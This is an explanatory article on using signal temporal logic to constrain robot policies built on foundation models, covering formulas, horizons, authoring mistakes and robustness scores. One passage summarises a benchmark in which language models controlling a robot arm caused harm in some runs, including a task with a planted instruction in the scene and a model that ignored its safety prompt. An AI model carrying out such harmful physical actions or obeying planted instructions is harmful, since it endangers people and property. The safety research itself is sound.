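# Signal temporal logic as a constraint on robot policies built on foundation models

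## The problem: a pretrained policy that does not know the rules

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "reach the charger within 150 steps and never enter the bedroom". A computer can determine whether a recorded run of a machine met such a requirement. Since about 2025, researchers have been using STL to restrict robots driven by foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. A foundation model lets a robot follow an instruction in plain English, often in a building that was not in its training data, but it does not guarantee that the robot will obey a given rule.

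Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, illustrate the problem with a wheeled household robot in a simulated house. The robot receives the instruction "find an alarm clock". It must also reach its charging station within 150 time steps, stay docked there for 10 steps, and keep out of the bedroom throughout. The house has two alarm clocks, one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom, so the robot can finish the task while keeping every rule. Yüksel and Aksaray first ran FLaRe, a pretrained navigation model, on the instruction alone. The robot drove straight into the bedroom and found the clock there, which completed the task but broke a rule. This is unsurprising, since FLaRe had received no information about the rules. The hard part is supplying the rules in a way that makes the robot keep them.

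### How the model picks an action

A policy maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Here, the policy takes an observation $o_t$ at each time step $t$, consisting of camera images and often the robot's joint positions, along with an instruction $\ell$ in ordinary language. It outputs a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid o_t, \ell)$. The robot's software samples an action from this distribution, executes it, and repeats the process with a new observation.

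*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the cycle in RT-2, the 2023 Google model that introduced the name vision-language-action model (VLA). Google's researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it to write robot commands as strings of numbers. When they asked it to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, it returned numbers encoding the gripper's target position, three angles and how far to open the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, and the model received a new image. Such a task could take dozens of rounds.

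VLAs typically learn by imitation. People record demonstrations, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big],$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is a short run of consecutive actions and the average runs over the demonstrations. The objective has no term for a rule. The pretrained model as it acts without any added constraint is the base policy, and researchers also call its action distribution the prior, because it is what a constraint method starts from.

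Models differ in how they represent the distribution, and the difference matters a great deal for anyone who wants to change it. FLaRe and two related navigation models, SPOC and PoliFormer, choose from a finite list. In the experiments of Yüksel and Aksaray the navigation part of that list has six entries: move 0.2 m forward or back, turn 30° left or right, turn 6° left or right. At each step a model of this kind computes one score, called a logit, for every entry. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

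$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With three actions and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since $e^{z}$ is positive for every finite $z$, softmax never gives an action zero probability. The three models share this output format but were trained differently. SPOC learned by imitating shortest-path demonstrations, PoliFormer learned from scratch by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and FLaRe is SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning.

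A robot arm that folds laundry needs finer control than a list of six moves allows. *π0* (2024) therefore describes a model that produces an action chunk, a sequence of future actions generated together, with 50 actions in each chunk. Its successor, π0.5, also uses chunks of 50. In the version that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines, each action has seven numbers (three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper), so a single pass produces 350.

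Both models generate the chunk by flow matching. The procedure starts from a chunk $A^0$ of pure random noise and repeatedly applies a small correction,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t),$$

until $\tau$ has gone from 0 to 1 and the noise has become a usable motion. The network supplies $v_\theta$, the direction in which to push the half-finished chunk. Diffusion, the other common technique, is a close relative: the network learns to undo noise that the trainers added to demonstrated actions, and generation removes noise step by step. In both cases a different random start can give a different chunk, and this is how the model represents a distribution at all. It can, for example, sometimes pass a table on the left and sometimes on the right, where a model that averaged its demonstrations might drive into the table. But there is no table of logits for an engineer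 to edit.

A dynamics model predicts where an action will take the robot, which neither kind of policy has to do. It is a function $f$ that computes the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$, from the current state and an action. For the household robot, this model can be very simple. The state is a position and a heading, moving forward shifts the position by 0.2 m along the heading, and turning changes the heading.

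The charging rule shows why prediction matters. Suppose that at step 101 the robot is 10 m from the charger by the shortest route. Getting there takes 50 forward moves, even without turns, and only 49 steps remain. The robot has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. Its camera image could be identical to the one at step 20, when there was plenty of time. Only a policy that counted steps could tell the two situations apart, and finding alarm clocks quickly does not require counting steps.

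### What current models can do, and what they do wrong

The base policies have become very capable. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced the model of that name on 10 November 2026 as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. The company says it can control anything from tabletop robots to full humanoids. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the developers tested it on more than 200 real-world tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Some tasks improved more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, humanoid robots sorted metal brackets into containers with 96% success, though Google DeepMind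 did not disclose the number of trials.

All of these figures count completed tasks. A bracket in the right container is a success whatever the arm passed over on the way.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often general-purpose models cause harm when they control a robot. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are harmless but have a dangerous obvious solution. For example, the robot must set a cup on a coaster, and a laptop is in the way. In the remaining tasks, a hand or a pet suddenly appears in the target container, a note in the scene contains a planted instruction, or the robot has to remember something from an earlier round, such as an allergy. The harm rate is the share of runs that end in harm or in a situation that would probably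 have led to harm without intervention. The tested models, such as GPT-6 Astra, controlled the arm through a software harness, so the results do not transfer directly to VLAs like π0.5, but they show how the strongest available reasoning models handle physical hazards.

| Model in control | Simulation, harm rate | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, harm rate | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
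| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 15.38% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 38.46% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.08% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 15.38% | 0.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.92% | 38.46% |

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose LEASH, which adds a written safety policy of 13 rules to the model's prompt. At three checkpoints, a second, faster model scores the task, each action, and operations such as opening the gripper or pouring, and the software blocks whatever scores too low. The improvement is large, but each harm rate of zero for the physical arm is based on only 13 runs, and 13 harmless runs in a row are still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%.

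### Why a prompt or safer training data is not enough

The simplest way to impose a rule is to add it to the instruction, for example by telling the robot to find an alarm clock, dock within 150 steps and stay out of the bedroom. This probably helps with models that follow instructions well. In the LEASH simulations, the first checkpoint stopped only about half of the harmful tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the safety policy in their prompts, refused the rest. Gemini 4 Argon, however, appeared not to follow the same policy in some simulated runs, which accounts for part of its remaining 5.80%. Zhu and colleagues did not test the prompt without the checkpoints, so its effect on its own is unknown. 凤凰网 reports that the same Gemini model scored 99.5% on a Google DeepMind test of resistance to disguised harmful requests. Evidently a model can be very good at refusing harmful requests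 and still carry out an ordinary one dangerously.

A prompt only shifts the probabilities of the policy's actions. Suppose the added sentence cuts the chance of entering the bedroom to 1% per step. Assuming for simplicity that the steps are independent and the robot is always near the door, the chance of at least one entry over 150 steps is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78%. A real robot spends most of its time away from the door, so its risk would be lower. But a rule containing the word "never" applies to the whole run, so even a small chance of entry at each step adds up.

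In some VLAs, the rule may not reach the part of the model that moves the robot. π0.5 first turns the overall instruction into a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the action chunk from the images and that subtask. Black and colleagues state that the action distribution depends on the subtask and not on the original instruction. A ban on the bedroom would therefore affect the motion only if the first stage happened to write it into the subtask or produced subtasks that led elsewhere. Smaller navigation models such as FLaRe are given requests like "find an alarm clock" or "visit every room in this house", and there is little reason to expect that a clause about step counts would steer them reliably.

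Training on safe data has a different weakness. Developers can leave collisions out of the demonstrations or penalise them during reinforcement learning, which is sensible for hazards that are the same everywhere, but many rules are local and temporary. Yüksel and Aksaray first ran the alarm-clock task with the bedroom off limits and the bathroom allowed. They then reversed the rules, and the robot was right to fetch the clock from the bedroom. Because the right choice depends on the current rules, no training data can teach a policy which clock to fetch unless the policy also receives the rule as an input. Even then, imitation makes a policy resemble its demonstrations only on average and does not limit what happens in an individual run. Imitation-trained policies are also known to do badly in situations their demonstrations did not cover.

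Yüksel and Aksaray separate the task from the rule. The model gets the task in English and pursues it as before, while separate software enforces the rule. For the software to do this, the rule has to be written in an unambiguous language.

### Where signal temporal logic comes from

The older language of this kind is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. It combines statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is docked", using operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express rules about order, such as that the robot must not dock until it has checked the stove, or that it must never enter the bedroom, but it is poorly suited to duration. "Eventually docked" holds even if the robot docks after ten thousand steps, long after its battery would have died. Chaining the "next step" operator 150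 times can express a deadline, but the resulting formula is unwieldy and still treats "docked" as true or false, without measuring how far the robot is from the dock.

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 to deal with continuous signals, such as a voltage or a position. Its basic unit is a comparison between a measured quantity and a threshold, such as "the distance to the charger is below 0.5 m". Every temporal operator has a time window, so "eventually" becomes "at some point between step 0 and step 150". Because the comparisons use real numbers, STL can also express by how much a run met or missed the requirement. Maler and Nickovic designed the logic for monitoring signals that a system has already produced. Using it to choose a robot's next action is harder because it requires predicting most of the signal, usually with a dynamics model.

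## Writing the requirement as a formula

Every STL formula refers to a signal, which is a set of numbers recorded at each time step. For the household robot, the signal is its position and heading. The smallest formula, called a predicate, is a single comparison with a threshold. Yüksel and Aksaray write predicates as $g(x) < d$, where $g$ is a real-valued function of the current state, such as the distance to the charger, and $d$ is a constant.

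Defining a room takes several predicates. A rectangular bedroom might extend from 4 m to 8 m east of the front door and from 0 m to 3 m north of it, so the robot is in the bedroom when four comparisons all hold. *Charger* and *Bedroom* below stand for combinations like this. Both depend only on the robot's position on a known map, whereas a predicate such as "a person is nearby" also depends on what the cameras detect.

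### The operators

A predicate is true or false at a single step. The operators build longer formulas out of predicates, and each has an exact meaning at a step $t$:

| Formula | Condition for it to hold at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| $\neg\phi$ (not) | $\phi$ does not hold at $t$ |
| $\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2$ (and) | both hold at $t$ |
| $\phi_1 \vee \phi_2$ (or) | at least one holds at $t$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ (always) | $\phi$ holds at every step from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
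| $F_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ (eventually) | $\phi$ holds at one or more steps from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\phi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\,\phi_2$ (until) | $\phi_2$ holds at some step $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\phi_1$ holds at every step from $t$ to $t'$ |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. "If A then B", written $A \Rightarrow B$, is short for $\neg A \vee B$. Always and eventually can each be defined from the other. A condition always holds exactly when its negation never holds, so $G_{[a,b]}\,\phi = \neg F_{[a,b]}\,\neg\phi$.

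Definitions of until differ slightly, and the difference can change the result. The table follows Yüksel and Aksaray, who require $\phi_1$ to still hold at the step when $\phi_2$ becomes true. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating English into STL, requires $\phi_1$ only up to the step before. Consider the rule "stay in the hallway until you are in the kitchen", where the two rooms do not overlap. No robot can satisfy this rule under Yüksel and Aksaray's definition, because it would have to be in both rooms at once, but a robot can satisfy it under the definition in *ReasonSTL*. Anyone who moves a formula from one software library to another should check which definition each library uses.

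### Building the charging rule

The charging rule requires the robot to reach the charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 steps and keep out of the bedroom. Reaching the charger is $F_{[0,150]}(\text{Charger})$, but a robot that rolls across the dock at step 40 and drives on would satisfy that. Staying for 10 steps is $G_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger})$. Joining the two with "and" gives the wrong rule, because both windows then start at step 0 and the robot would have to sit on the charger from the outset. The solution is to put one operator inside the other:

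$$F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger}).$$

The nested formula holds if, for some step $t'$ from 0 to 150, the robot is at the charger at every step from $t'$ to $t'+10$. The inner window starts when the robot docks, so the formula means "dock and stay". Suppose the robot arrives at step 120, leaves at step 125, comes back at step 140 and stays until step 155. The first visit is too short, but $t' = 140$ works, so the formula is true. If the robot had come back at step 152 instead, the formula would be false however long it then stayed. Both ends of a window count, so $G_{[0,10]}$ covers 11 recorded states, and a robot that is at the charger only from step 140 to step 149 is one state short.

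Adding the ban on the bedroom completes the rule:

$$F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger}) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,160]}\,\neg\text{Bedroom}.$$

The ban lasts until step 160 because docking can take that long, so "never" has become "not in the first 160 steps". Yüksel and Aksaray allow runs of up to 500 steps, but their software stops restricting the model after step 160. A robot still looking for the clock could therefore enter the bedroom at step 161 without breaking the formula. Extending the ban to the whole run requires $G_{[0,500]}\,\neg\text{Bedroom}$.

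When Yüksel and Aksaray reversed the rules about the rooms, they also added the clause $(\neg\text{Charger})\,U_{[0,150]}(\text{Stove})$. *Stove* is true when the robot is at the kitchen counter facing the stove. The robot therefore had to check the stove before docking, and it drove to the kitchen first.

### How much of a run a formula needs

The formula horizon is the number of future steps that can affect whether a formula is true. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, compute it from the inside out. A predicate needs only the current step, so its horizon is 0. Putting "not" in front of a formula leaves the horizon unchanged, and joining two formulas with "and" or "or" gives the larger of their two horizons. "Always" adds the end of its window to the horizon $h(\phi)$ of the formula inside it:

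$$h(G_{[a,b]}\,\phi) = b + h(\phi).$$

"Eventually" follows the same rule. For "until", *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) gives a horizon of $b + \max\{h(\phi_1), h(\phi_2)\}$. Nested windows add up because the inner formula may have to start as late as step $b$ and then need its own full horizon, as *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) explains in its derivation.

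In the charging rule, *Charger* has horizon 0, $G_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger})$ has horizon 10, and the nested formula has horizon $150 + 10 = 160$. The bedroom ban also has horizon 160, so the whole requirement does too. A recording of steps 0 to 160 is therefore always enough to decide whether the robot complied. Without time bounds, no finite recording could refute "eventually docked", since the robot might dock one step later, or confirm "never in the bedroom".

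The horizon is the most steps it can take to decide whether the formula is true or false. The formula is already false if the robot enters the bedroom at step 12, but confirming that it is true requires waiting until step 160, because the ban runs until then.

Long horizons can require a lot of computation. Venkataraman and colleagues describe an earlier learning method that had to store the last $\tau$ states, which turns $m$ possible states into $m^\tau$ possible histories. With 100 positions and 10 steps, there are $10^{20}$ histories. Their own method replaces the history with a few flags that record how far the robot has got with each part of the formula.

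### Safety formulas and deadline formulas

The methods for enforcing STL differ in which formulas they can handle, depending on how early a violation shows. A safety formula, such as $G_{[0,160]}\,\neg\text{Bedroom}$, becomes false as soon as the robot does what is forbidden. Software that predicts one step ahead can detect that the next move would enter the bedroom and block it. A deadline formula, such as $F_{[0,150]}(\text{Charger})$, requires something to happen within a window. It becomes false only at step 150, so no earlier move looks like a violation, even though a robot still 10 m from the charger at step 101 can no longer arrive in time.

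In the classical theory, a bounded deadline also counts as a safety property, because a missed deadline can eventually be detected. A robot's controller needs to detect a coming violation while it can still prevent it. Whether it can do so depends on the machine as well as the formula. The household robot can turn on the spot, so it always has a move that keeps it out of the bedroom. A car at speed may already be unable to avoid a forbidden area several steps before it gets there, and then even a simple ban requires predicting further ahead.

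*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) handles only safety formulas and checks one predicted step at a time. For the charging rule, this check would keep the robot out of the bedroom but would not ensure that it reaches the charger in time. Yüksel and Aksaray developed their method to cover deadlines as well.

### Common patterns

Most published requirements for robots combine a few patterns. In the table, an operator without a window applies until the end of the episode, and $R_0$ to $R_3$ are regions on the map.

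| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | $G(\neg R_1 \wedge \neg R_2)$ | Stay out of both regions | Safety |
| Geofence | $G(R_1 \vee R_2)$ | Stay inside the allowed regions | Safety |
| Ordering | $G(\neg R_2) \vee (\neg R_2\; U\; R_1)$ | Do not enter $R_2$ before visiting $R_1$ | Safety |
| No return | $G(R_0 \Rightarrow G(\neg R_0 \Rightarrow G\,\neg R_0))$ | After leaving $R_0$, never go back | Safety |
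| Timed visit | $F_{[0,60]}(\text{Charger})$ | Reach the charger within 60 steps | Deadline |
| Ordering with a deadline | $(\neg\text{Charger})\;U_{[0,150]}(\text{Stove})$ | Check the stove within 150 steps, and before docking | Deadline |
| Visits in any order | $F_{[0,180]}R_1 \wedge F_{[0,180]}R_2 \wedge F_{[0,180]}R_3$ | Visit all three regions within 180 steps | Deadline |
| Repeated visit | $G_{[0,105]}\,F_{[0,15]}(\text{Charger})$ | Recharge at least every 15 minutes | Deadline |

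The first four formulas are the ones Kapoor and colleagues tested. Their ordering rule is a safety formula because it begins with "or never enter $R_2$ at all", so a robot that visits neither region complies. A plain "until" would require the robot to reach $R_1$.

Yüksel and Aksaray's rule about three regions allows the visits to happen in any of six orders. Nesting the visits, as in $F_{[0,60]}(R_1 \wedge F_{[0,60]}(R_2 \wedge F_{[0,60]}R_3))$, fixes the order but requires deciding in advance how to divide the 180 steps. Adding $(\neg R_2)\,U_{[0,180]}\,R_1$ and $(\neg R_3)\,U_{[0,180]}\,R_2$ to the original formula fixes the order without dividing the time.

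The signal can also come from a software agent, such as one that books travel or runs code. It could be the money spent so far, the number of requests in the past minute or the time since the start. With one step per second, $G_{[0,3600]}(\text{spent} < 50)$ would keep spending below 50 for an hour. No published work appears to apply STL to these quantities. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes STL as a natural fit for robots and lists six tools for language-model agents that use linear temporal logic. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) controls the order of an agent's tool calls, also without STL. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that meters calls, tokens and running time, but it treats them as budgets and reserves the most that each call to the model could use before making the call. The closest use of STL is in *Confidence over Time*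 (2026), where formulas score a language model's reasoning by how its confidence changes over the steps, but do not restrict the reasoning.

### Common mistakes

A formula can be grammatical and still mean something its author did not intend. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate English requirements. In one of them, a vehicle's speed $v$ had to go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote

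$$F_{[0,30]}\big(v > 100 \;\Rightarrow\; G_{[0,20]}(v > 100)\big).$$

Every possible drive satisfies this formula, even one where the car stays parked. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the formula is true if the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the first 20 seconds make the formula true. The correct version is $F_{[0,30]}\,G_{[0,20]}(v > 100)$, which has the same form as "dock and stay".

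An "if" condition goes inside the "always" operator, as in $G_{[0,160]}(\text{Smoke} \Rightarrow F_{[0,30]}(\text{Exit}))$, which means that whenever there is smoke, the robot must reach the exit within 30 steps. A run without smoke also satisfies this rule, so a developer who tests the robot 200 times in a smoke-free house will get a satisfaction rate of 100% and learn nothing about how it reacts to smoke. Dokhanchi and colleagues call such runs vacuous and detect them with a second formula, which for this rule is $G_{[0,160]}\,\neg\text{Smoke}$. Any run that satisfies this second formula should not count as a test of the rule.

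Swapping the two temporal operators is another easy mistake. $F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger})$ requires one long stay at the charger, whereas $G_{[0,150]}\,F_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger})$ requires the robot, at every step up to 150, to be at the charger within the next 10 steps. At 0.2 m per move, the robot could go only about a metre away before having to turn back, which rules out most searches for alarm clocks. The swapped form is right for repeated visits, and Venkataraman and colleagues use it for a drone that must recharge every 15 minutes during a two-hour mission. Their outer window is $[0,105]$, not $[0,120]$, because the last 15-minute period begins at minute 105.

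As that example shows, an inner window starts counting from the step at which the outer operator applies it. Suppose an author wants the robot to be docked from step 140 to step 150 and writes $F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[140,150]}(\text{Charger})$. The windows add up, so the stay could begin anywhere from step 140 to step 290. Computing the horizon exposes the error, because it is 300 for a rule that was supposed to end at 150. The same confusion can arise in the control software. If a program evaluates $F_{[0,150]}$ from the current step each time the robot moves, the deadline also moves one step later each time, and the robot never has to dock.

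### When a formula is impossible or conflicts with the task

If the charger is in the bedroom, no run can satisfy the charging rule. A program that treats *Charger* and *Bedroom* as unrelated symbols will miss this, because the contradiction lies in the map coordinates. To catch such contradictions, Dokhanchi and colleagues first split overlapping predicates into parts that do not overlap. "Speed above 80", for instance, becomes "above 100" or "between 80 and 100". Their debugger then checks whether the formula is impossible to satisfy or always true, whether one of its clauses is redundant, and whether some part makes no difference to the result. Splitting the predicates can take exponential time, but formulas written by people are usually short.

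Such a check uses only the formula, so it cannot detect a deadline that is too tight for the building. In 150 steps of 0.2 m, the household robot can cover at most 30 m, and each right-angle turn takes another three steps. If the charger is 32 m away, the rule is physically impossible to satisfy, though it is logically consistent. Detecting this requires a map and a dynamics model.

Satisfying the formula may also prevent a robot from completing the task. If the only alarm clock is in the bedroom, a robot that obeys the rule will fail to find it. Yüksel and Aksaray's second clock avoided this conflict. Kapoor and colleagues placed their regions at random. When their software blocked every action that it predicted would break the avoidance rule, task success fell from 82.5% to 72.5% for SPOC and from 82.0% to 81.0% for FLaRe. A random region can cover the target or the only doorway leading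 to it, in which case no method could complete the task without breaking the rule. Part of the loss may therefore come from the formulas, though SPOC's much larger drop suggests that the policy matters as well.

### Can people check a formula by reading it?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with 55 adults, most of them from the general public. Each participant saw ten formulas, each paired with a map of a simple grid game. The blue player wins by reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Participants had to decide whether every path that satisfied the formula would win. The formulas contained 43 to 97 symbols and used only "always" and "eventually", spelled out in English.

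Hurley and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. One group only had to say whether a formula was valid. The other two had to draw three winning paths before calling a formula valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, the software also rejected any path that did not satisfy the formula. The results exclude four participants who thought aloud and eight who gave up.

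| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so drawing paths roughly doubled the time with no clear benefit. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths did not satisfy the formula they were meant to illustrate. Some participants missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole clauses. When a formula was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had found examples of good behaviour and concluded that the formula excluded bad behaviour.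 One participant did the opposite and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a much better way to find a gap in a rule.

An earlier experiment with 62 people, reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), found an accuracy of 45%. This is not necessarily a worse result, because participants had three possible answers instead of two. Presenting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants tended to approve formulas, including faulty ones, and participants familiar with formal methods were particularly overconfident.

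Both experiments probably overstate the difficulty of a rule as short as the charging rule. Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote their formulas in grid coordinates, without named quantities such as "distance from the opponent". Only seven participants rated their knowledge of formal methods above 3 out of 5. But the participant who wrote the formula that a parked car satisfies had a background in logic, and that formula was short.

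Software can help by showing what a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example signals for a formula so that the person writing it can check them against what they intended and revise the formula. The logicians who wrote the paper's driving rules found the tool useful for their own formulas. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people the runs that only just satisfy a formula, since these are the most likely to follow the rule without serving its purpose. To find these runs, a program has to measure how close each run comes to violating the formula.

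## Scoring a trajectory against the formula

The standard measure is robustness, a number that is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Its size shows by how much. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, motivate it with two signals that both obey the rule that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. A yes-or-no check gives both the same result, even though one obeys the rule comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little random noise makes it violate the rule. Fainekos and Pappas worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the measure for STL and added a second one for timing.

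### From predicates to a single number

The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula. In the table, $\rho(\phi, t)$ is the robustness of $\phi$ at step $t$.

| Formula | Robustness at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| $g(x) < d$ | $d - g(x_t)$ |
| $\neg\phi$ | $-\rho(\phi, t)$ |
| $\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2$ | the smaller of $\rho(\phi_1, t)$ and $\rho(\phi_2, t)$ |
| $\phi_1 \vee \phi_2$ | the larger of $\rho(\phi_1, t)$ and $\rho(\phi_2, t)$ |
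| $G_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ | the minimum of $\rho(\phi, t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ | the maximum of $\rho(\phi, t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\phi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\phi_2$ | $\max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\big(\rho(\phi_2, t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho(\phi_1, t'')\big)$ |

"And" takes the minimum score because both parts have to hold. "Always" is "and" applied across time steps, and "eventually" is "or" applied the same way. For "until", the program tries every step $t'$ at which $\phi_2$ might become true, takes the lowest score among $\phi_2$ at $t'$ and $\phi_1$ at the steps before it, and keeps the highest of these minimums.

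The example is a short run of a robot that can move up to a metre per step. *Charger* means the robot is less than 0.5 m from the charger, and *Clear* means it is more than 1.0 m from the bedroom.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to charger (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *Charger* margin | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Distance to bedroom (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
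| *Clear* margin | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

"Reach the charger and keep clear of the bedroom" is $F_{[0,4]}(\text{Charger}) \wedge G_{[0,4]}(\text{Clear})$. The first part scores 0.2, the largest *Charger* margin, and the second scores 0.3, the smallest *Clear* margin. The whole formula scores $\min(0.2, 0.3) = 0.2$, so the robot complied with 0.2 m to spare.

"Reach the charger and stay one more step" is written $F_{[0,3]}\,G_{[0,1]}(\text{Charger})$. The inner formula's score at each step is the smaller of that step's margin and the next one's, which gives −1.5, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.1 for steps 0 to 3. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, so the trajectory scores −0.1. The robot broke the rule by 10 cm because it had drifted to 0.6 m by step 4.

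The formula for "keep clear until at the charger", $(\text{Clear})\,U_{[0,4]}(\text{Charger})$, scores highest at $t' = 3$, where the *Charger* margin is 0.2 and the smallest *Clear* margin up to that step is 0.3. Its score is the smaller of these, again 0.2.

The score for an "if A then B" rule is the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$. A run can therefore score very well just because A never occurs, as when the smoke rule is applied in a smoke-free house.

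### What the sign guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. This property, which logicians call soundness, holds for every formula, however deeply its operators are nested. Yüksel and Aksaray use only the sign of the score. Their software predicts a complete trajectory for each action and checks whether its robustness is above zero.

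A score of exactly zero does not show whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. A robot 0.5 m from the charger violates "less than 0.5 m" and satisfies "at most 0.5 m", but both predicates give a margin of zero because the subtraction is the same for $<$ and $\leq$. Treating zero as success by convention does not solve the problem, since the formula's negation also scores zero and only one of the two can be true. Programs also use different conventions. Yüksel and Aksaray require a score above zero, whereas the robot controller in *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) moves on to its next subtask at zero or above. A developer can avoid the issue by requiring a small positive margin, which also allows for rounding errors.

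The guarantee applies only to the recorded steps. The robot in the example may have come closer than 1.0 m to the bedroom between steps 3 and 4 without either step showing it. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions for extending a result to the time between recorded steps. The main condition is that the signal must not be able to move further between two steps than the score allows, so a robot with a small margin must be recorded more often.

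### How much disturbance the margin covers

A tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around a trajectory contains every trajectory that stays within $\varepsilon$ of it at every moment. Fainekos and Pappas define the ideal margin as the radius of the widest tube whose trajectories all satisfy the formula or all violate it. Computing this radius directly is usually impractical, but they prove that the min-max calculation never gives a larger number, provided that each predicate's margin is a true distance to the boundary of its region. The first formula in the example meets this condition, so any run that stays within 0.2 m of the recorded one at each step also reaches the charger and keeps clear.

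The condition on the predicates is easy to overlook. Suppose a programmer avoids a square root by writing "inside a circle of radius 2 m" as $x^2 + y^2 < 4$. A robot 1.9 m from the centre then scores $4 - 3.61 = 0.39$. The positive sign correctly shows that the robot is inside the circle, but the size of the score is misleading because a push of only 0.1 m would take the robot to the edge.

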